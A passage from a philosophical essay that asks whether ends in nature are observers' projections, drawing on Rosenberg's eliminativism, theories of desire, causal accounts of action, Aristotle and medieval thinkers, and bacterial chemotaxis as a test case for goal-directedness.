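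Spaemann argues that people can move their bodies only because living bodies are already directed toward ends, since nobody would know how to steer a body if an agent were a mind inside a machine. He adds that believing that ends suddenly entered a purely causal world with the first human beings takes more faith in miracles than any talk of purposes in nature. *Robert Spaemann e la normatività del reale* (Allodi and Miranda, 2019) presents his recovery of ends as a way to avoid both naturalism and "spiritualism", the view that mind stands apart from nature.

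The remark about miracles is persuasive if the dualist also thinks that human beings evolved gradually from other animals, but less so if the dualist believes that God creates each soul. Few of the people who call natural ends projections would want to defend their view in this way, because most of them, like Spinoza, hold that human beings obey the same laws as everything else.

### Rosenberg's denial that there are desires

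A critic who rejects real ends altogether can deny that anyone has desires. That denial is part of eliminative materialism, the view that beliefs and desires don't exist and that a mature science of the brain will do without them. William Lycan says that nobody quite holds this view, and that its best-known defenders have endorsed it as a plausible conjecture or a good bet.

In *The Disenchanted Naturalist's Guide to Reality* (2009), an essay for the National Humanities Center, the American philosopher Alex Rosenberg argues that physics has had no place for purposes since Newton and that the physical facts fix all the other facts. Darwin then explained how blind variation and natural selection make living things look designed. Rosenberg concludes that there are no purposes in biology, human affairs or human thought. In a book quoted in *A Guide to Reality, Part 13*, he adds that science makes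 us deny that "we ever make plans".

Several philosophers replied to the essay on the Center's website. Michael McKenna pointed out that none of the parts of his car can go fast, but the car can. Brian Leiter asked what it means for physics to "fix" the facts. If it means only that every event is also a physical event, physics may fix facts about people's purposes along with all other facts. Rosenberg answered that he has no objection to things above the level of physics as long as they are compatible with it. The argument from physics is therefore less important than it looked, because he still has to show that desires are incompatible with physics.

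Rosenberg's reason is that nothing physical can be about anything. If desires are anything, he says, they are arrangements of matter in the brain, and one piece of matter can't be about another merely because of its structure, its location or what caused it. He mentions a test that he thinks such relations fail, which is whether they depend on how a person thinks of a thing, as desires do. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta but not his mother, although Jocasta was his mother. Physical relations such as distance are different, because if he was standing next to Jocasta, he was standing next to his mother, whatever anyone called her. This difference is a real difficulty for anyone who wants to explain desire in physical terms. But Rosenberg needs the stronger claim that no physical relation, however complicated, could pass the test.

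In *How to be an Eliminativist*, Rosenberg describes how a rat's brain tracks its location. Some cells fire according to the size and shape of the rat's box, and others according to its speed and direction. "Place cells" in the hippocampus combine these signals. A researcher who records these cells can tell where the rat is and which path it will take, without supposing that it believes anything. He says these processes do for the rat exactly what beliefs are supposed to do but are nothing like beliefs. Human brains have the same kinds of cells in a similar arrangement, so he infers that people have no beliefs or desires either.

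Feser and Rosenberg both assume that people and animals are alike, but Feser reasons from his own hunger to that of animals, whereas Rosenberg reasons from cells in rats to people. The recordings from those cells don't settle who is right, since they may show what a rat's belief about its location consists in, rather than that it has no such belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* reports a similar reply from Zenon Pylyshyn, who said that a computer's circuits are the wrong level at which to look for its symbols. Rosenberg also says that he is concentrating on beliefs, but the presupposition argument depends on desires. He says little more about desires than that some cells store the results of reward and punishment.

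Rosenberg still speaks of projection. *A Guide to Reality, Part 14* (2014) quotes him as saying that neurons project an "illusion of aboutness", which he compares to the apparent motion in a film. A film projector has no desires, so if brains project in that way, premise 1 is false.

But illusions normally need someone who takes things to be other than they are, and taking things to be some way is an intentional state. Rosenberg sees the problem, and in a footnote to the 2022 paper he says "illusion" should be understood as describing behaviour that fails to correspond in structure to certain real features of the surroundings. On this account, when the watcher says the rat wants to eat, she makes sounds that don't match anything in the rat. Yet the sound of her sneezing wouldn't match anything in the rat either, and it isn't an illusion. The difference seems to be that her remark is supposed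 to match something in the rat.

Rosenberg takes his notion of correspondence from Nicholas Shea, who explains representation partly by "task functions". These are processes with outcomes that natural selection, learning or their contribution to survival has made stable. Rosenberg could use them to say what the remark is supposed to match. He regards them as ordinary causal processes without purpose, but someone who thinks ends are reducible might say he has just described some ends.

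### The charge of self-refutation

The quickest objection to Rosenberg is that he believes there are no beliefs. He called it "puerile" in 2009 and said he had avoided writing "I believe that". Feser (2013) reports that Rosenberg describes the charge of incoherence as "powerful" and "serious" in a later paper, and suggests that only the quick version had seemed childish to him. If there is a contradiction, it is between the sentence "there are no beliefs" and what somebody must be doing to assert it, not within the sentence itself.

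Paul Churchland sets out the objection more carefully in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981). According to the objection, a statement of eliminative materialism is meaningless unless it expresses a belief and an intention to communicate. If the statement is true, there are no beliefs or intentions, so it is meaningless and therefore not true. Churchland replies that this argument depends on a theory of meaning that takes beliefs and intentions for granted, and that an eliminativist can reject that theory rather than eliminative materialism.

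He illustrates this with an argument he owes to Patricia Churchland, about an imagined time when people think living things differ from dead ones because they contain vital spirit. Someone denies that vital spirit exists. His opponents reply that if he is right, he has no vital spirit, so he must be dead and his words are meaningless. These opponents have assumed the theory he rejects, and Paul Churchland thinks critics of eliminativism do the same.

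The parallel shows that the objection is not a proof, but the parallel is incomplete. People can tell that the man is alive without knowing what life is, and biologists later explained life without vital spirit. An eliminativist would similarly have to explain what asserting something is, and what makes an assertion right or wrong, without mentioning beliefs or intentions. In 1981 Churchland could offer only imagined futures, such as one in which people communicate in strings that are neither true nor false.

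Rosenberg appeals to Brian Skyrms's mathematical models, in which signals evolve among creatures as simple as microorganisms because the signals help them coordinate. This makes it credible that signals can be useful without anyone intending anything by them. But Rosenberg also wants to claim that eliminativism is a better theory than its rivals, and usefulness alone doesn't show this, because a useful signal can be inaccurate. Rosenberg himself says that many words have helped people survive while describing the world badly.

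Paul Boghossian makes a stronger version of the charge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that the reasons for denying content to thoughts apply equally to sentences, so the eliminativist has to say both that no sentence has truth conditions and that some sentences about content are false. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey reply that this again begs the question, because many eliminativists deny that sentences get their meaning from truth conditions. They admit that the eliminativist needs another account of meaning, but think this makes the view implausible, not incoherent.

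Rosenberg accepts that eliminativists should not simply assume notions of truth and falsity when they prefer one theory to another. He proposes that successful theories have some property, as yet unknown, which he calls "eurt", and that weak ones have another called "eslaf" ("true" and "false" spelled backwards). He will gladly use truth and falsity instead if philosophers ever make sense of them. Until then, he can't say what is good about his own theory except that it predicts better. René van Woudenberg (2020), in *Self Defeat, Inconsistency, and the Debunking of Science*, accuses him of self-defeat over a book in which Rosenberg says that beliefs and desires are as unreal as phlogiston and don't explain even in part what Talleyrand or Hitler did.

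Rosenberg's claim that brains store information, though not in sentences, raises a similar difficulty. Feser (2009), in *Rosenberg responds to his critics*, answers that intentionality never required sentences, only directedness toward an object. Rosenberg later clarified that he means information in the engineer's sense, in which one event carries information about another if it changes the other's probability. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age in this sense. But in 2009 he also said that brains store a good deal of misinformation, and a change in probability can't be mistaken. To explain misinformation, he would again need something like a function that a brain state fails to perform.

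Rosenberg can reply that critics who point to desires are begging the question, because they assume what he denies. They need an independent reason to think he is wrong. Spinoza can't make the same reply, because his own account starts from people's wants.

One contributor to the discussion at the National Humanities Center drew a comparison with cold fusion. When two scientists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, most others concluded that they must have made a mistake somewhere, because the claim conflicted with so much that was already well supported. One can say the same to Rosenberg, because it is more certain that hungry people want food than that no arrangement of matter could ever be about food. Rosenberg would object that common sense has been wrong before, and that the feeling of wanting something is no guide to what happens in the brain. But the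 evidence that people want food includes what they do as well as what they feel. They walk to the kitchen, move whatever is in the way, and go out to a shop if the cupboard is empty. To reject this as evidence of desire, Rosenberg needs his claim about matter to be very secure, but its main support is that nobody has yet explained to his satisfaction how a brain state could be about anything.

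## What kind of end a desire needs

Even if Rosenberg is wrong and people do want things, the presupposition argument also requires that desires be directed at ends. An "end" here might be what someone desires, such as a cup of tea. It might be what the desire itself is for, as a heart is for pumping blood. Or it might be something good that the desire responds to, as fear responds to danger.

The object of a desire, the desire's function and the person's good often coincide. A thirsty woman desires water, the function of her thirst is plausibly to get her to drink, and water is good for her. But suppose Nora craves saccharin in her tea. She desires a sweet drink. If people like sweet things because sweetness led their ancestors to sugar, the function of her craving may be to get her sugar, which saccharin doesn't contain. If it is also midnight and she has an exam in the morning, the tea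 may do her more harm than good. Conversely, someone's desire to hear a string quartet may respond to something good, though natural selection never favoured anyone for listening to quartets.

If an end is just what someone desires, the claim that desires have ends is close to a truism, because anyone who desires must desire something. The claims that every desire has a function and that every desire responds to a good are stronger, and whether either is true depends on what desires are.

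### Dispositions to act

On the simplest motivational view, an animal desires something if it is disposed to act so as to bring that thing about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire gives the counterexample of a woman who stutters. She is disposed to act in ways that produce stuttering, but she doesn't want to stutter, so her behaviour regularly has this outcome without having it as an end.

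Most supporters of the view, including Michael Smith, therefore speak of a disposition to do whatever one believes likely to work. This deals with the stutterer, who doesn't look for ways to stutter. Dennis Stampe replied with the example of a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault, and is made so nervous by this belief that she serves that way. She is disposed to do what she thinks will lose her the point, but she doesn't want to lose it. One could answer that she isn't disposed to do *whatever* she thinks would lose it, since she wouldn't hit the ball into the crowd. But a nervous enough player might be drawn into each way of failing as she thought of it.

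Ruth Millikan and David Papineau avoid the problem by defining desires as states that have the function of producing actions, an idea that Papineau also uses to explain what desires are about. The tennis player's belief may cause a double fault, but that is not its function. On this theory every desire has a function, even if it never performs it. The theory also makes what a desire is for closer to what is desired. A supporter could say that the function of Nora's craving is to get her a sweet drink, and that getting sugar is only the function of the wider system that produces such cravings.

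Some desires, such as Nora's wish that it had not rained yesterday, seem to have nothing to do with action. Supporters of the motivational view can deny that this is a real desire, or say that she has some disposition to act but is too sensible to act on it.

### Pleasure and the appearance of good

Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on any radio he finds turned off. He doesn't want to hear anything, and he sees no point in what he does. He has the disposition that the motivational view requires, but it sounds wrong to say that he wants the radios to be on.

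In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies says that the man lacks pleasure in the thought of a radio being on. Smithies holds that to desire something is to feel pleasure when one imagines it, or to be disposed to. Defining desire as a disposition to feel pleased on learning that one has got the thing would leave out desires that end when one learns this. Smithies's example is Charlotte, who wants to watch an obscure sport again only as long as she doesn't know whether she will get the chance. She enjoys the thought of watching it, but would lose interest if she found out that she could.

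On this theory, desires need not lead to action. Smithies accepts Galen Strawson's example of the Weather Watchers, imaginary creatures that are rooted to the ground and care about the weather but have no disposition to behave in any way. They can still want sunshine, because they can enjoy the thought of it. If such creatures are possible, there could be desires in a world where nobody acted for an end, which is another reason to limit the presupposition argument to desires that lead to action.

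Other philosophers think the man with the radios doesn't desire what he brings about, because it doesn't strike him as good. An old version of this idea, perhaps held by Socrates, is that to want something is to believe it good. David Lewis showed that one way of making this precise conflicts with standard decision theory, because rational people revise their beliefs and their desires by different rules. Stampe and Graham Oddie compare desire to perception instead. A man who believes exercise is good but finds it wholly unappealing doesn't want to exercise. They say that wanting to exercise is having it *appear* good, much as a stranger can look like Mikhail Gorbachev to someone who knows he isn't.

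Lauria and Deonna explain that, in Oddie's view, a thing can appear valuable to someone even if they don't believe it is valuable, and even if it isn't. Nora's tea may seem good to her at midnight without being good. So even theories that define desire by goodness require only that desirers represent things as good, and someone who thinks that nothing is really good could accept them. On these theories, though, Nora's desire can be mistaken even if she gets what she wanted, because what she wanted may not be good.

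Carruthers's *Pleasure and Desire*, which summarises part of his 2025 book, gives a biological account of how this happens. He argues that pleasure represents adaptive value, roughly the contribution that something makes to survival and reproduction. People just find one prospect more attractive than another, without thinking of it in those terms. He says a desire represents an action or outcome and has pleasure built into it, so the desire is correct if the action or outcome has the value it seems to have. Nora's craving for saccharin could then be incorrect even if she satisfied it completely.

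Carruthers concludes that philosophers have the direction of fit of desires backwards. In his view desires, like beliefs, should match the world, and the resulting intentions should make the world match them. He makes an exception for the urge to move that comes with a desire, which does aim at changing things. He also says that pleasures are correct or incorrect because they carry information about adaptive value. But information in the engineer's sense can't be mistaken, as Rosenberg's talk of misinformation showed. The pleasure saccharin gives is mistaken only if pleasure is supposed to track value and has failed to. Carruthers can say that pleasure is supposed to track value, since he thinks the information it carries explains its role in decisions and learning. In that case a desire has an object, represents it as valuable and depends on something with a function.

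### Learning from reward

Fred Dretske and Timothy Schroeder connect desire with learning. When a rat presses a lever and a pellet drops, the rat becomes more likely to press again. Dretske suggested that an animal's desires determine which outcomes have this effect on it. Schroeder developed this suggestion into a full theory, on which an animal desires food if it uses representations of food to drive learning from reward.

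Part of Schroeder's argument is that one brain structure, the reward system that releases dopamine, is the common cause of the actions, the pleasures and some of the thoughts that people associate with desire. Carolyn Morillo had reached a similar view but identified the release of dopamine with pleasure itself. Schroeder replied that pleasure is only one of its effects, and there is some evidence for this, since rats without a working reward system still seem to enjoy tastes. He says the system's own function is to produce learning.

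On Schroeder's theory, a creature that could neither move nor feel could want sunny days, if it could represent them and learn from them in the right way. This is hard to accept, but Schroeder can answer that desire is a natural kind, and that people may be as wrong about its essence as they once were about water's.

To learn from reward, an animal must represent an outcome, but the outcome need not be good or seem good. Learning from reward also gives functions to behaviour. If a rat presses a lever because pressing it brought food before, then bringing food is a selected function of the pressing. But that function belongs to the learned behaviour, and Schroeder's definition doesn't require the desire for food to have a function of its own.

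### Rats and the good

Theories that explain desire in terms of goodness still have to account for rats, which seem to want things without representing anything as good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, it is doubtful that rats even perceive goodness in a way that would let them form a concept of it. If rats can want food without representing it as good, it is unclear why people would need to.

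One reply is that a thing can appear good to an animal that has no concept of goodness, just as a gap can look too wide to a rat that has no concept of width. This is reasonable, but the rat shows how the gap looks to it by refusing to jump. Similarly, the evidence that food looks good to the rat is that the rat goes to it. If looking good involves nothing more than that, the theory is hard to distinguish from the motivational view it was meant to replace.

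Smithies says that the evaluation lies in the pleasure, not in anything the animal thinks. An animal that feels pleasure in imagining food is already in favour of it. A rat therefore needs no idea of value to desire food, but it must be able to imagine the sight or smell of it. Smithies accepts that some simpler creatures may enjoy and dislike things but desire nothing, because they can't imagine how things might be otherwise.

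Carruthers demands less, because he thinks pleasure can be unconscious, as when signals from the gut carry information about sugar and fat to the brain, and that it represents value as a quantity, without concepts. A rat could easily have states like that. This seems to me the most promising reply for someone who wants desires to be evaluations, but it succeeds by changing what they evaluate from the good Socrates had in mind to something like what is good for survival and reproduction.

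Kent Berridge's experiments with rats separate motivation from signs of pleasure. Rats given amphetamine, which raises dopamine, run faster to sugary food but don't lick their lips any more than usual when they eat it. They will even work for food that seems to disgust them, wiping their mouths and shaking their heads when they eat it. Rats with very little dopamine may starve unless someone feeds them, yet they show the usual signs of enjoying sugar. Berridge describes the first case as "wanting" without "liking" and the second as the reverse. Smithies replies that unless the rats on amphetamine enjoy the prospect of the food, they don't want it and are like the man with the radios.

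His reply is consistent, but it loosens the connection between desires and ends. A rat that hurries to a dish, and would go round an obstacle to reach it, behaves as if it has an end. If Smithies is right, it might do this without desiring the food. Experimenters can test whether a rat still seeks a food after they have made it unattractive, but they would need other evidence to show that the rat enjoys imagining it.

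### Acting in order to get something

What someone desires becomes an end in the strict sense when she does something for the sake of it. The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known account of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates it with Larry, who goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Larry also wants cream soda and believes Gus sells it. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but he went for the haircut. Davidson argued that the difference must be causal. Larry's desire for a haircut and the belief that went with it caused him to go, and his desire for cream soda did not.

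If Davidson is right, Larry's end is simply the object of the desire that moved him. This resembles Spinoza's treatment of the man who builds a house, except that Davidson doesn't deny that Larry has an end. George Wilson, one of Davidson's critics, proposed that to do something intentionally is to do it *in order to* do something. According to the lecture notes *Wilson’s teleological alternative to causalism*, Davidson would probably have agreed, and then explained "in order to" in terms of beliefs and desires that cause the action in the right way.

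The words "in the right way" are there because of an example of Davidson's own. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This desire and belief so unnerve him that his hold loosens. They have caused the movement he believed would get him what he wanted, but he didn't loosen his hold intentionally or in order to get it.

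Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The climber's desire caused the movement in the wrong way, and a causal theory has to specify the right way. It can't define the right way as the way desires cause movement when people act for the sake of what they want, because acting for the sake of something is what the theory is meant to explain.

### How each side handles the climber

Alfred Mele suggests that an intention must be the proximate cause of an action, with nothing in between. In the climber's case, panic comes between the desire and the movement. But signals in the nerves and muscles come between any intention and the hand movement it causes, so Mele has to explain why the panic counts as an intermediary and these signals don't.

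Other causalists look at what would have happened if things had been slightly different. A man who meant to let go would have opened his hand wider if the rope had been sticky. If he had noticed that the rope was latched to his hips, he would have stopped and dealt with the latch. The nervous climber's hand would have slipped in the same way whatever he noticed. Harry Frankfurt similarly thought that whether something guides the movement while it is going on matters more than what set it off.

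In *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, McDonnell appeals to Stephen Yablo's principle that a cause should be proportional to its effect. Roughly, it should include what made the difference and leave out what didn't. One could apply this to the climber by saying that any equally upsetting thought would have loosened his grip, so it didn't matter that this one was about getting rid of the weight, whereas what the thought is about does matter when a man lets go on purpose.

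The proposals about feedback and guidance are the most convincing of these, because they identify something plainly missing in the climber's case. They also bring the causal theory closer to the older accounts of goal-directed behaviour, since a movement that adjusts to sticky ropes and latches is plastic and persistent. An experimenter could describe the adjustments without using the word "end". But the guidance has to be *toward* what the agent wants, and critics suspect that this reintroduces teleology. Davidson himself doubted that anyone could fully define acting for an end in causal terms.

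G. F. Schueler and Scott Sehon think the whole attempt is a mistake. Sehon (2008), in *Teleology and Degrees of Freedom*, holds that we explain what someone does by citing the state of affairs she was directing her behaviour toward, and that this is not a kind of causal explanation. On his view the climber poses no special problem. The climber wasn't directing his hands toward anything when they slipped, so no explanation by ends applies, whatever caused the slip.

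Sehon still has to explain what makes it true that Larry went for the haircut and not for the cream soda. He and Guido Löhrer discuss Mary, who eats asparagus that is both healthy and delicious. If she would not have eaten it had it been unhealthy, but would have eaten it had it been bland, then she ate it for her health. They think these counterfactuals are true because of the teleological structure of her action, not because of causes. But the test can fail, since Mary might have eaten the asparagus for her health and still have eaten it for the taste had it been unhealthy. The test also resembles the one causalists use for the climber, which raises the question of what the two sides disagree about.

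The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Sehon's *Free Will and Action Explanation* (2016) mentions two objections that Sehon tries to answer. One is that he leaves it unclear what makes an explanation by ends true. The other is that some behaviour has such an explanation but isn't action. In Mele's example of this, Martians secretly take over a man's body and move it just as he means to. He may still be acting if they would stop as soon as he changed his mind, since they are then rather like an artificial limb, but he isn't if they would carry on regardless. But these cases differ in what controls his body, and that looks like a question about causes.

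Löhrer (2006), in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, called the dispute a stalemate because causalists had no causal definition of deviance and their opponents had trouble with counterfactual situations. A stalemate gives Sehon only limited support. The failure so far to define acting for an end in causal terms is some evidence that it can't be done, but philosophers have also failed to define many things that nobody thinks are irreducible features of the world. A middle position is also possible. Sehon argues that if everyday explanations of action were causal, they would reduce to physical science, which he thinks they don't. Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, answers that many of them are causal, but in a different sense from the explanations of physics.

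The presupposition argument requires only that Larry has an end whether or not anyone describes him as having one, and both sides accept this. They disagree about whether his having it consists in something else. Davidson's account identifies Larry's end by what his desire is about, but it assumes that the desire is for a haircut without explaining what makes it so.

In *Intentional Actions and Final Causes* (2023), Ferenc Huoranszki denies that ends come from desires. He describes a patient who hopes that his leg will jerk when the doctor taps his knee. The leg jerks, and this movement satisfies his desire, but he didn't move his leg in order to satisfy it. If he had, he would have been disappointed, because he was hoping for a reflex. Huoranszki also denies that an end has to be good or that an action has to be well chosen. Someone who puts salt in his coffee, mistaking it for sugar, still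 does it to sweeten the coffee.

He concludes that behaviour is intentional because it occurs for the sake of an end, and that the agent need not have represented the end beforehand. Otherwise, he says, we would have to credit spiders and bees with desires and intentions, which he finds incredible. One difficulty for his view is that people sweat to cool down, but they don't sweat intentionally. He answers that intentional action always involves trying, and that a spider can try to spin a web in his study without having any picture of the web. This may be true, but it is no easier to say what makes the spider's movements a case of trying than to say what gives them an end.

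## Animals seeking food as a case of ends without projection

Huoranszki's example of a spider that tries to spin a web without having any picture of the web has precedents in the second book of Aristotle's *Physics*. Aristotle pointed out that spiders, ants and swallows make things without practising a craft or deliberating. He also noted that plants grow leaves that shade their fruit and send their roots down for food. Nobody thinks that a plant considers where to send its roots. If webs, nests and roots are nevertheless for something, acting for an end doesn't require thinking about it. Aristotle added that even craft doesn't involve deliberation, perhaps because a shipbuilder who has mastered his trade no longer has to work out each step.

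Aristotle's opponents, among them Empedocles, thought that useful parts could arise without being for anything. They argued that rain falls because vapour rises, cools and turns to water, and corn grows as a result. Front teeth might likewise come up sharp and back teeth broad by necessity. On their account, animals whose parts happened to suit them survived, while others, such as Empedocles's oxen with human faces, died out. Aristotle answered that teeth come up this way always or nearly always, whereas coincidences are rare. Since he thought such things must be either coincidences or for an end, he concluded that teeth are for an end.

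Something can happen regularly without being either a coincidence or for a purpose. Aristotle himself observed that nobody calls frequent rain in winter a coincidence, yet it may fall for no purpose. His point about regularity is stronger as an objection to Empedocles, whose account explains why badly built animals died but not why the survivors' young grow the right teeth. Darwin's theory can explain that because it includes inheritance.

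Aristotle's example of spiders doesn't depend on the argument from regularity, but it establishes less than he supposed. It shows that if animals act for ends, they don't need to deliberate to do so. Someone who believes that every end needs a mind can agree that a spider doesn't deliberate. They can then conclude either that the spider has no end or that some other mind supplies one, and medieval philosophers tried both answers.

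### Ends that move only by being known

An end comes after the actions taken to reach it, so it is hard to see how it could cause them. Pasnau (2001), in *Ancient and Medieval Theories of Intentionality*, traces the standard medieval answer to the Persian philosopher Avicenna. Suppose a woman crosses town to meet a friend. The meeting hasn't happened yet, but Avicenna thought it already existed in her soul, and that an end is a cause only as it exists there. He held that the same form can exist both in a mind and in the world, so the meeting itself moves her, not merely her thought of it. John Duns Scotus later called this view the common opinion.

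Aquinas, in the question *Man's Ultimate End*, argued that every agent acts for an end, because an agent not fixed on some particular effect would not do one thing rather than another. But he thought that only rational creatures direct themselves, since only they grasp what an end is. Everything else needs a mind that knows the end to direct it, as an arrow does. He still distinguished animals from mindless things, holding that God leads a sheep toward an end it perceives, such as grass, and a stone toward an end it doesn't perceive.

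The same idea appears in the last of Aquinas's five arguments for God, which reasons from the regular and beneficial behaviour of mindless things to a mind that directs them. *Notes on Finality in Aquinas's Fifth Way* traces the argument to the chapter of the *Physics* that discusses spiders. Aristotle concluded from the spiders that an end needs no deliberating agent, whereas Aquinas concluded that the agent must be outside the animal.

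William of Ockham believed as a Christian that all of nature serves ends, but he denied that reason could prove it. He thought reason alone gives no ground for supposing that fire burns for the sake of anything. For him, the evidence that an agent acts for an end is that it could act differently in exactly the same circumstances, as people can when they choose freely. Ockham nevertheless assigned ends to animals because their appetites change. This fits badly with his own standard, since a change of appetite is a change in the animal, and so the circumstances are no longer exactly the same.

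His younger contemporary John Buridan thought that the real explanation of a swallow's nest is the bird's inner nature, the influence of the season, and God. In his view, people say that swallows build for the sake of their young because it is easy to see the young and hard to discover a swallow's inner nature. As Pasnau reads him, Buridan allowed this way of talking because it is useful, but denied that it gives a genuine explanation. He treated most human ends similarly. If a woman goes to market for a tunic, her desire for the tunic causes the trip. Getting the tunic is an effect of the trip, so it can't also be the cause.

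Buridan was right that unhatched chicks can't cause a swallow to gather mud, but he assumed, as Avicenna and Ockham did, that an end has to be a cause. If the swallow's inner nature and the season together produce behaviour directed at raising chicks, the chicks need not cause anything, and nobody need have them in mind. Whether this is possible depends on what makes behaviour directed at an end, if not knowledge of that end.

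### The premises of the animal reply

According to the animal reply, it consists in how the animal's movement depends on its surroundings and its needs. For the rat in the box, the argument goes like this:

1. The rat's movement depends on where the food is and on what the rat lacks.
2. Animals moved in this way before there was anyone to describe them.
3. Movement that depends on these things in this way is directed at an end.
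4. So some ends are not projections.

Premise 1 describes what anyone can see. If the dish is on the left, the rat goes left, and a rat that has just eaten may not go at all. The premise refers only to what the rat lacks, so unlike Spaemann's argument about hunger, it doesn't require the rat to feel anything.

Premise 2 is hard to deny because animals were finding food for hundreds of millions of years before there were people. Even if facts about the distant past depend on the people who now describe it, ends would be no less real than the teeth and stomachs of extinct animals, which would depend on describers too.

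A projectivist should deny premise 3. She can agree that the rat's path depends on the dish and on the rat's empty stomach. But the crossing has many effects. It brings the rat to the food, warms its muscles, leaves a scent on the floor and wears down its claws. To say that the rat crosses in order to eat is to pick out one of these effects as what the crossing was for. She thinks observers pick it out by thinking of what they would want if they were hungry, and that the dependence doesn't pick out any effect. A follower of Avicenna would also deny premise 3, but because he thinks nothing has an end unless some mind knows it.

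The defender has to say more about the words "in this way", because dependence alone is not enough for directedness. A shadow's position depends on where the sun is, but the shadow isn't directed at anything.

### How a bacterium climbs a gradient

On the usual proposal, an animal's movement is goal-directed only if it shows persistence despite disturbances and plasticity of route. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives Nagel's example of the water in human blood, which stays at about 90 per cent whether someone drinks a litre of water or sweats on a hot day. Both tests identify an effect as the goal without relying on an observer's wishes. When a rat looks for food, its claws wear down by different amounts on different routes, but every route ends at the food.

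A bacterium is a good test case because biologists know in detail how it moves, and few people would say that it wants anything. *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the gut, swims by rotating six to eight stiff filaments called flagella. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* describes the two movements this produces. When the flagella turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that drives the cell forward in a fairly straight line, a movement called a run. When they turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles, staying in nearly the same place but ending up pointed in a new direction.

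If nothing nearby attracts the cell, a run lasts about one second on average and a tumble about a tenth of a second. *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* (2021) found a similar rate, about 0.9 tumbles per second, from about 630,000 seconds of tracked swimming. The chance that a tumble will begin in the next instant doesn't depend on how long the run has lasted. So with an average of one second, about 37 runs in 100 last longer than one second, and about 14 last longer than two.

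Now suppose the water has more sugar on one side. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* explains that *E. coli* responds to changes in concentration over time as it swims, rather than comparing the concentrations at its front and back. According to *Persistence of direction increases the drift velocity of run and tumble chemotaxis* (2007), the cell compares the concentration over the past second with that over the three seconds before. If the concentration has risen, the cell is less likely to tumble, so its run tends to last longer.

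Proteins inside the cell make this comparison possible. *The type IV pilus steering committee* describes how a chemical outside the cell binds to a receptor, which passes the signal to the enzyme CheA. A repellent causes CheA to attach phosphate to the protein CheY, which then makes the flagella turn clockwise. An attractant such as sugar has the opposite effect, so the cell tumbles less.

The cell never turns toward the sugar. After a tumble it sets off at an average angle of about 60 to 70 degrees to its old course, and the new course may be better or worse. Howard Berg and Douglas Brown, who tracked single cells in the 1970s, found that the cells tumbled less often when swimming up a gradient. *Adaptation and Optimal Chemotactic Strategy for E. Coli* notes that they did not tumble more often when swimming down it. *Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion* reproduced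 both results with a single mechanism, so separate mechanisms for responding to better and worse conditions are not needed to explain them.

Longer runs up the gradient are enough to bring a cell closer to the sugar. *Biased reorientation in the chemotaxis of peritrichous bacteria Salmonella enterica serovar Typhimurium* reports that in earlier studies upward runs lasted about 1.5 times as long as downward ones. A cell that swam only straight up or straight down the gradient, equally often and at 30 micrometres a second, would move 45 micrometres up in a 1.5-second run and 30 back down in a one-second run. Including two tumbles, this would take 2.7 seconds and leave the cell 15 micrometres closer to the sugar, a gain of about a third of a millimetre a minute. A real cell swims at all angles, so it gains less.

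This behaviour passes both tests. Cells drift toward the sugar from any side, and if an experimenter moved it, they would drift toward its new location. Collisions with water molecules can turn a swimming cell by as much as 90 degrees in ten seconds, yet the drift continues. The pattern appears only over many runs. The *Salmonella* study followed 23 cells one at a time, and some showed no difference between upward and downward runs. *3D spatial exploration by E. coli echoes motor temporal variability* (2018) found that even a single *E. coli* cell varies a great deal when tracked for long enough. An observer who watched one cell for ten seconds would have almost no evidence that it was directed at anything.

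The bacterium only partly fits premise 1. Its movement depends on where the sugar is, but nothing in the mechanism just described detects whether the cell already has enough.

### Balls, thermostats and homing torpedoes

The ball in a bowl seems to pass the tests too. Nagel tried to exclude it with a condition he called orthogonality, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure. Roughly, the disturbance and the response that compensates for it must be able to vary independently. The bacterium meets this condition, since without CheY the sugar would no longer affect how often the cell tumbled. As long as the bowl keeps its shape, the ball fails it, because the ball's distance from the bottom determines how hard gravity pulls it back. But bending the bowl would change the pull at a given distance, so whether the ball fails Nagel's condition depends on what counts as part of the system.

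Another possible test is whether something can get round an obstacle. A ball rolling down a slope stops at a pencil taped across it, whereas a rat walks round a board. Okasha describes *Portia* spiders, which make long detours while hunting, even when this means losing sight of their prey. Experiments showed that the spiders follow a simple rule about where there are horizontal lines in view, which usually leads them to the prey, although they seem to scan the ground and plan a route. A detour is therefore good evidence of plastic behaviour but poor evidence of planning. This is consistent with the animal reply, which doesn't assume that animals plan.

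A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heater on when someone opens a window and off when the sun comes in. It passes both tests and meets Nagel's condition, since cutting a wire would disconnect the heater from the thermometer. Its end is extrinsic, because somebody chose the setting to be comfortable, but the pattern of corrections is independent of observers and would continue if everyone left the house.

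Suppose the installer wires the thermostat backwards, so that the heater comes on when the room is too warm. The room then gets as hot as the heater can make it, and returns to that temperature after someone briefly opens the door. By the two tests, the system is now directed at that temperature. Everyone would call the thermostat faulty, but because they know what it was for. The tests identify the outcome a system tends to reach, so they can't show that this outcome is the wrong one.

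Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow gave the example of a torpedo that homes in on its target in their 1943 paper, which started the modern discussion of such machines. If the ship turns, the sound of its propellers comes from a new direction and the torpedo turns too. Few animals pursue anything more persistently, although reaching the target destroys the torpedo, just as reaching poisoned bait and eating it kills a rat.

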